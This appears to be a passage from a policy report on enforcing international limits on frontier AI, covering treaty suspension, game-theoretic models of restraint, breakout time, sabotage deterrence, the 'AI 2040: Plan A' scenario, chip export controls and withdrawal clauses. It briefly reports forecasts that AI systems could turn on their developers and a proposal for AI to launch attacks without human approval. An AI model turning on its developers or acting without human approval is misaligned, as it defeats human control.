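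If one party breaches a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend or end it if they all agree. A party that the breach particularly harms can, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Where one state's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others may suspend its own duties. Disarmament is the usual example, because a state that secretly rearms threatens everyone who disarmed. A limit on frontier training would be similar, so if China broke it, Japan could lift its own limits.

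A state must normally give written notice and wait three months before it suspends a treaty, unless the matter is especially urgent. The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example takes about as long. An AI treaty should therefore set its own, much shorter deadline, which the convention permits. (The United States never ratified the convention but treats many of its rules as customary law.)

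An injured state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful when used to push a violator back into compliance. The UN's International Law Commission set out their limits in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible where possible and may not involve force. The United States described withholding New START data from Russia in 2023 as a countermeasure. Countermeasures suit small violations better than suspending the whole treaty does. If China turned inspectors away from one data centre, the United States could refuse a comparable Chinese visit and leave the limits on training in place.

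### The arithmetic of restraint

Game theorists usually study this kind of bargain as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one cheats by racing while the other shows restraint, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game lasts only one round, racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

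Repetition can change the result. Suppose each state shows restraint until it sees the other cheat, and then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is how much weight a government gives the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 today. δ is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that the contest will still be open next period.

Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good if

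3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two governments that dislike each other could meet this condition. But the condition assumes that each sees the other cheat within one period. If a violation goes unseen for *k* periods, the cheater gets 5 in each of them before the payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before the other side notices | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
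|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For a government with a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30. Cheating is worth less than that (28.7) if it stays secret for six periods, but more (30.9) if it stays secret for seven. In practice, nobody knows in advance how long a secret will last. If the other side has a fixed chance *q* of noticing in each period, restraint is worth at least as much as cheating only when the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). With a 25% chance of noticing, that minimum is 0.8.

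Racing forever after a violation is a drastic response when monitors sometimes raise false alarms, since a single mistake would end the agreement permanently. Milder punishments can work nearly as well. Suppose the parties race for two periods after a violation and then return to restraint. The cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so restraint holds if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. Temporary punishment is therefore enough when violations are detected promptly, but even permanent punishment is too weak when detection is slow.

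### When the cheater wins first

The model assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once the other side starts racing. This may be false for AI. If secret training gives a state a lead that the others can never close, the state might keep getting 5 in every period whatever they do. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ) and restraint only 3/(1 − δ), so cheating is the better choice at every discount factor. Patience helps sustain restraint in the ordinary game, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government values a permanent lead more.

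Reciprocity works only if the other parties can detect a violation and respond within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage once it starts to break the agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months, so that other governments would have time to act.

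Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, but the speed of progress gives some idea of how quickly a lead could grow. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a violator kept up this pace while everyone else made no progress, its horizon after *t* months would be 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as theirs, or about three times as long after six months and ten times after a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, so a year of undetected cheating would give the violator a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

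A hidden project would probably progress more slowly, because it would have fewer chips than the leading companies. METR's time horizon measurements are also open to dispute. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time matters more for estimating breakout time.

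*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that benchmarks greatly overstate how capable models are at real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a violator would need longer to gain a useful lead than METR's trend implies.

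Other evidence suggests that breakout time is shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if AI systems do speed up the research that produces better ones, a violator's lead could grow faster the longer the violation went unnoticed.

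These figures describe how fast a lead might grow, but nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. A tenfold longer horizon might let a state disable its rival's military networks, or it might only make software cheaper.

### Gaining time to respond

The parties can gain time by treating preparations as violations, as the INF Treaty did with missiles outside their listed sites. An AI treaty could likewise ban owning a large undeclared group of chips, so that the other parties could respond before any training began. This only helps if the available detection tools can find the chips.

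The parties can also set the limit well below the level they fear. If models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP and the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴, as the MIRI draft does, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would break the ban more than nine months before it reached the dangerous level, and the other parties would have that time to find it. This hundredfold margin would disappear in about four years if the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold each year, and in two if it falls tenfold.

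Fear of losing control of AI could encourage restraint more than either measure, because it makes cheating less attractive in the first place. Cheating has a payoff of 5 only if the cheater can control what it builds. If there is a 10% chance that it can't, and the resulting disaster would lower its payoff by 25, the expected payoff falls to 2.5. Restraint, with a payoff of 3, is then better even if nobody would punish the cheater. Each side might still race if it expected the other to, since most of the danger would then exist anyway and falling behind would add to it. So the treaty would mainly have to reassure each government that the other was holding back.

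*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees an important difference between AI and nuclear arms control. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to harm the country that owns it, but he considers it more likely than not that, under current conditions, AI systems would turn on their developers. However, the payoff from cheating depends on what leaders believe. A president who is confident that his country's engineers have solved this problem will value cheating at 5 again, whatever the real danger is.

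### Threatening sabotage

A state that expects punishment to come too late may prefer to stop the cheater from succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Because each state expects this, none has much reason to try. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

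Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement could be stable if governments work to maintain it. Rivals would need to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and be open enough with one another to avoid mistakes. MAIM needs no treaty, and it could deter even a state that expects to win an open race, because sabotage would take away its lead.

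The threat works only if states can tell when a rival is making such a bid. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. A state could overlook a dangerous project, or mistake an ordinary commercial expansion for one and attack a nuclear-armed country without cause. A cyberattack may also fail if the developer keeps copies of its work elsewhere. Leaders who fear that bombing a data centre might start a war may hesitate until it is too late.

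A treaty would make some of these mistakes less likely, because a breach of an exact training limit is much easier to recognize than an "aggressive bid". But bombing another country's data centre is a use of force, which the law of countermeasures does not permit. A government that rejects foreign inspectors because they intrude on its territory is also unlikely to find foreign saboteurs more acceptable.

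### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which a US–China deal survives these pressures. The scenario is a recommendation, but they mean the events that follow the deal as predictions. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

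In *Plan A*, the two governments agree in 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion driven by automated AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish their research, and companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Each state regulates its own companies, and the others verify what happens in the research data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

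The plan assumes that the two countries can find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both can audit. If one of them hid the remaining 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that estimate is right, there is plenty of time to detect small hidden projects. Declared data centres keep growing throughout the pause, so the greater danger is that a party will suddenly use its own for forbidden work.

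To deter violations of the deal, each side would be able to destroy the other's new computing power. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China would build in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If one side broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres, ideally without killing anyone. Both would then be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The proposal is called mutually assured compute destruction.

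*Plan A* respects sovereignty in the sense that it creates no global regulator. But each government would have to put its most valuable machines on foreign soil, where its main rival could switch them off or blow them up. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his colleagues see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like the plan. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers the alternatives worse.

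In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the pause could make a later race far more dangerous. The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even if inspectors noticed a violation within a few days, they might be too late, and the violator could copy its models to a safe place before any attack.

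Davidson worries most that the victim of a breach would choose not to retaliate. Suppose the United States broke the deal in 2040, when China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own too. Both countries would then have to rely on older chips in storage, and the United States has ten times as many. Retaliation would ruin much of China's economy and leave it further behind. The Chinese government would retaliate only if it feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than an American lead, and a later government might not share that fear.

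He suggests that the parties could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but both governments would have given up control over whether to attack another country's property, and a false alarm could trigger an attack.

Other critics doubt that the deal would get that far. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet, but the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers monitoring and destroying computing power in detail but includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. That is a serious gap in a system based on retaliation, because the parties need to agree on what counts as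 a violation before either can safely punish one.

Davidson would rather start by limiting the growth of computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software. A violator would then have far fewer chips to race with, so the others would have more time to respond. However, better software can leak to hidden projects much more easily than chips can, and the parties would have to stop building data centres and chip factories that their companies badly want.

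## Can trade and access to chips make states join and comply?

A government can respond to a violation by stopping trade with the violator, rather than by racing, which adds to the danger it wanted to avoid, or by bombing a data centre, which may start a war. Each party can do this through its own customs office, without a central court or agency, and can also apply the penalty to states that never joined the treaty. For AI, advanced chips are the obvious goods to withhold because only a few countries can make them.

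### What the ozone treaty did to outsiders

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol worried that CFC factories would move to countries that stayed out. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) therefore required every party to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the parties then extended the import ban to finished goods. By 1993, most parties had to refuse refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs from non-parties. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea because customs officers would have had no practical way to identify those goods.

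South Korea had good reasons to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol's trade rules threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. It joined in February 1992, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The OECD lists several other reasons for joining, including financial help and the extra ten years that developing countries had to comply.

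Such a threat can grow stronger as more states join. Suppose the treaty's limits would cost a state *c*, its trade in the affected goods is worth *b*, and parties to the treaty account for a share *s* of that trade. Staying out costs the state *sb*, so it should join once *sb* ≥ *c*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, it should join once parties make up 40% of its trade. Each new member raises *s* for the states still outside, which can lead more of them to join.

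The OECD found the same accelerating effect in the ozone treaty, but money helped to start it. India and China made clear that they would not join without aid, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) explains why other countries believed the trade threat. Severe punishments usually lack credibility, often because they also hurt whoever imposes them. But a party that was closing its own CFC factories had a strong reason to keep foreign CFCs out, since imports would have ruined its industry without saving any ozone. The treaty could therefore enforce participation by itself. By Barrett's account, the parties never had to carry out the threat, although the bans were legally in force.

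The parties treated one later breach leniently. In 2008 and 2009, South Korea exported about 55 tonnes of a newer group of ozone-depleting chemicals to a state that had not accepted the limits on them. According to UNEP, the other parties closed the matter once South Korea promised to stop.

States can also use trade to punish a party that breaks the rules. Barrett's example is the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them but left punishment to the injured party, the European Union. Less than a year before a US presidential election, the EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

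### How large a penalty?

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that countries form a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his 15-region model, clubs without a tariff hold together only if they do almost nothing to cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% is enough to bring in every region. At $50 the tariff must be about 5%, and at $100 the club stays small even with a 10% tariff.

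So the more a commitment demands of a state, the larger the penalty has to be. A threat that persuades a state to report its training runs may be much too weak to make it give them up.

Barrett doubts that governments would carry out severe tariffs on unrelated goods, and thinks they might start a trade war if they did. He would rather divide a problem into separate agreements and enforce each by whatever means suit it best. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that two older treaties, the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste, also restrict trade with non-parties, but only in what they cover. A similar AI treaty would restrict trade in chips and the equipment for making them, but not in unrelated goods such as cars and soybeans.

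### Who controls the chips?

The most advanced AI chips pass through several narrow points on their way to a data centre.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments able to stop exports |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Other factory equipment and chemicals | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
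| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC, for most leading chips | Taiwan |

The United States can restrict more chip sales than the table suggests. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips that other countries make with American software or equipment, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to sell to a Brazilian customer.

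This concentration makes a threat to withhold chips much easier to organize than the ozone threat. If the five governments in the table joined a treaty, *s* would rise to nearly 1 for almost every country that buys advanced chips. Any one of the five could also interrupt the supply on its own, but a promise to deliver chips is reliable only if all five keep it.

An embargo works slowly because chips already delivered keep working for years. A violator that owns 30,000 of them can finish the three-month training run in the earlier examples before it needs another shipment. Trade is therefore better suited to getting states to join, and to gradually weakening a long violation, than to stopping a quick one.

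### What the United States restricts now

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed course several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

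Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let in only limited numbers over the summer. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still Beijing's aim. AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had now stopped shipping them, but she did not explain why.

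Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes as a loophole in the ban on physical sales. To close it, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

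The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure based on a chip's peak speed), or about 760 H200s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a customer just under the threshold could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five or six weeks but would need about ten years for one of 10²⁶. Operators must add together data centres that work as one, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of several linked buildings.

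The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights.

### Protecting a lead or enforcing a rule

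These controls resemble the ozone treaty's trade measures but serve a different purpose. BIS (2026) justifies the November rule on national security grounds and describes the United States as the global leader in the technology. It does not name anything China could do to get the chips. South Korea could escape the CFC bans by signing the protocol and keeping to its limits, but a Chinese company that stopped all dangerous training would still need the same licence.

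To use the earlier algebra, suppose foreign chips are worth 5 to China and limits on its training would set it back by 2. If it can get the chips only by accepting the limits, it should accept. If the United States withholds the chips either way, accepting the limits would leave China worse off by 2.

China might also doubt the offer. If it thinks the chips will arrive with probability *p*, and its own factories can replace a share *h* of them, it should accept only if

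5*p*(1 − *h*) ≥ 2.

If China has no domestic chips, it needs to be 40% confident that the other side will keep its promise. If it can replace half the foreign chips with its own, it needs to be 80% confident. If it can replace more than 60%, even a completely reliable promise is not enough.

Controls that protect a lead raise *h* and lower *p*, which is the wrong direction for both. *h* rises because the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. James (2026) argued in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the chips had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic ones were already taking over the market. American policy on the H200 has also changed often enough to keep *p* low.

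The controls could still be useful to a treaty, because Washington could offer to lift them. But the offer would need written terms that cover what China must do, who decides whether it has done so, and how soon it would get the chips.

A chip embargo is also less convenient for those who impose it than the CFC ban was, because it costs American companies billions and they lobby against it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Meanwhile, some politicians would like to deny China computing power whatever it does. An American president would therefore face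 pressure to sell chips to China even if it broke the treaty, and to withhold them even if it complied.

### Chips in exchange for restraint

The best-known bargain of this kind is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and in return were promised, in article IV, "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. The article set no amounts or deadlines and created no fund.

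Developing countries have complained ever since that the suppliers kept this promise poorly. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sensitive sales and gives no vote to countries that only buy. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which was still outside the treaty, so India gained trade that other states had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. Stauffacher concludes that access in an AI bargain must be "real, funded, and early".

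A second problem is that the reward can help a state break the agreement, as India's reactor also shows. The kind of benefit therefore matters as much as its size. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days.

| Benefit | Can suppliers withdraw it after a violation? | Could it help a violator? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only future deliveries, unless the chips need a renewable licence | Yes, in large numbers |
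| Computing time in another country's data centre | Immediately | Little, if the operator checks large jobs |
| Open models | No | Yes, if the model itself is dangerous |
| Money, perhaps from a levy on AI companies | Only future payments | Indirectly |

Renting out computing time gives suppliers the most control, which is a drawback for the recipient. If a government runs its hospitals on rented machines abroad, another country can cut off its access. Keeping the chips on its own soil would better protect its sovereignty but make the agreement harder to enforce.

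Stauffacher emphasizes open models most, which anyone can download and change. He thinks countries can get most of the development value by adapting them to local languages, farming or health care, at a fraction of the cost of training their own. His example of a model others can build on is Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. He also proposes that neighbouring countries pool their money for regional computing centres, and that development banks pay for electricity, internet connections and training as well as machines, since donated chips are useless without power and engineers.

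These are sensible development policies, but some of them give a treaty little leverage. A country can download Apertus, or one of the leading Chinese models, without joining a treaty. Regional computing centres provide more leverage, because suppliers can reserve them for states that follow the rules and stop expanding them for those that don't.

The ozone fund shows one way to share control over such benefits. Seven developing and seven industrialized countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. Rich countries had paid in about $2.3 billion by 2007, according to Barrett. A single leading AI company now spends many times that on data centres in a year.

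### Getting round an embargo

Smugglers already supply many of the chips that export controls forbid. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about a kilowatt per chip, that would be some 1.5 million chips, fifty times as many as the three-month run needs. The ozone treaty had a smuggling problem too, and in 1997 its parties agreed to license every import and export of the chemicals it controls. A shared registry would track chips in a similar way, and more governments would have a reason to run it honestly if they set the limits jointly with Washington.

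Making its own chips is a more lasting way for China to get around an embargo. Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without ASML's best machines, but a government that sees chipmaking as a matter of survival will accept high costs. Each year of embargo also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers.

A country can also obtain capable AI without training it from scratch, by downloading an open-weight model or distilling a foreign one. Chip controls do little to prevent either. Both methods mainly help states catch up with existing models, so an embargo may still slow a state that wants to build something new. But if efficiency improves as fast as Ho suspects, the embargo's effect on such a state will shrink too.

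Finally, China can retaliate. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The measure closely copied the American rule on foreign-made chips. Within weeks, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce, China suspended it for a year, but it had shown that China also controls a supply other countries depend on.

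### Is it legal, and is it coercion?

World trade law forbids most export bans, but it makes an exception for actions that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, while the United States insists that each government decides for itself. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. A chip ban under an AI treaty would probably fit the exception, but so might a ban that only protects a country's lead in AI, and the parties cannot count on trade law to allow the first and forbid the second.

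A harder objection is that pressure from chip-rich states itself breaches sovereignty. A country that needs chips to run a modern economy, and can buy them only if it signs, has not consented very freely. The usual reply is that selling states are sovereign too and may choose their customers. International law mostly supports this reply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American pressure on Nicaragua, which included ending aid, cutting the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposing a full trade embargo. The court held that these economic measures did not break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although the embargo did break a treaty between the two countries.

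Trade pressure can be legal and still be unfair. Barrett asks who is entitled to decide what another country must do and how to punish it, and thinks trade penalties that enforce an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy. The November rule is open to this criticism. Brazil and Malaysia had not broken any limit they had agreed to, yet their companies now need licences that American companies operating there can often avoid.

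An AI treaty could answer this objection well by copying the Montreal Protocol, which let a state that refused to join trade like a party if it kept the limits and reported its data. India, for example, could refuse on principle to sign an AI treaty and still buy chips, as long as it declared its large data centres and stayed below the compute threshold. It could reject the treaty's institutions, but it couldn't use other countries' chips for dangerous training. The objection would also be much weaker if the supplier states accepted the same limits for their own companies.

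### Which holdouts would move?

A holdout is a state that could develop the restricted technology but stays outside the agreement. Access to chips would work best as an incentive for holdouts that want a large AI industry and must import the hardware, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil. They do little frontier training, so they would give up little by joining and could gain a lot of computing power. The Emirati company G42 showed how strong this incentive is when it sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment while seeking closer ties with American suppliers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. But these countries could play suppliers against each other if China began exporting good chips without conditions.

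The threat of losing access to chips would hardly affect North Korea, Iran and Russia, because sanctions already cut them off from most legal chip sales. For now, their lack of computing power limits the danger they pose.

It is doubtful that access to chips would persuade China to join and comply. A firm offer might have helped a few years ago, and may still help for a while because Chinese companies remain short of computing power. But Beijing left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse rather than depend on them. China seems much more likely to accept limits because it fears the technology, or because the same limits would bind the United States, with chips as an added incentive.

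Nobody can put this kind of pressure on the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory cut off its companies, but all four depend on American protection, and their factories depend on American software and tools.

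## What happens when a state wants to leave?

A state that nobody can pressure, such as the United States, will keep to limits on AI only while it thinks they serve its interests. Before it signs, it will want to know how it can get out. An exit clause lets a state leave the treaty by notifying the other parties and waiting for a set period. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that the state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left.

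A withdrawal clause is a concession to sovereignty, sometimes an explicit one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause on extraordinary events lets a party leave "in exercising its national sovereignty", according to the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*

A right to withdraw can make a treaty stronger. Helfer compares it to insurance against a bad bargain. More states will ratify if they can leave easily, and they may accept stricter limits too. But a state can also leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Parties that expect this will put less effort into complying.

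Most treaties never lose a party. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 of 5,416 treaties. Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep states from leaving. The UN Charter has none, yet Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and returned the following year.

### Breaking a rule for a while

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend a duty without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled such a clause for trade. Two governments first bargain over a penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers in repeated rounds. In each round, an unexpected shock can raise the political pressure to protect domestic companies. A government under heavy pressure can pay the penalty, raise its barriers for one round and return to cooperation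 without facing retaliation.

The size of the penalty for using an escape clause matters most. Suppose a government usually gains 2 from breaking a promise for one round, but 6 in an emergency. With a penalty of 1, it will break its promise constantly. With a penalty of 4, it will do so only in emergencies. If the penalty is 10, it will never use the clause and may abandon the whole agreement in an emergency. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate penalty makes agreements easier to reach, deeper and more durable.

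There is some evidence that flexibility makes states more willing to cooperate. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied antidumping duties, the main form of flexibility in the World Trade Organization (WTO). States with domestic laws that let them use these duties were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The penalty for using an escape clause worked less well than the theory predicts. Governments used the escape clause in the earlier world trade agreement 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that the compensation they were supposed to offer gradually became trivial.

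An escape clause suits tariffs better than training limits. A government can lower a tariff again after an emergency, but a state that suspended its training limit for three months would return to the treaty with a more powerful model. The penalty would have to include sharing the model with the other parties or deleting it under inspection, and a government that had built it in an emergency would probably refuse to do either.

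### How much notice do treaties require?

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined how treaties regulate permanent withdrawal. By Helfer's account, 60% of the 142 treaties in its random sample had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. Notice tended to be longer where each party could gain by cheating while the others complied. Treaties tended to make parties wait longer before they could give notice where governments wanted to bind themselves against their own later temptations. An AI agreement would have both problems, so this pattern favours a long notice period and perhaps a few initial years in which nobody may leave.

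Long notice periods do not necessarily deter states from signing a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods. However, only about 2% of the treaties required more than twelve months' notice, and leaving a fisheries agreement late is much less dangerous than falling behind in AI. The study also found that states prefer the kinds of exit clause they have signed before, which may make them less willing to accept an unusual clause in an AI agreement.

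### Finke's plan for loosening the limits

A state may also want to leave because the limits have served their purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers how the parties to an agreement should decide when to relax its limits. The paper assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, but some countries outside the agreement still have a modest ability to build frontier AI. No party can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. The paper also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially.

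Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to manipulate the result.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state can still get out if its own view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition.
4. Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

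Accuracy comes first because the parties expect both great danger and great benefits, so relaxing the limits too early or too late would be costly. Sovereignty comes second because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke grades seven options:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits stay unless all parties agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
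| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
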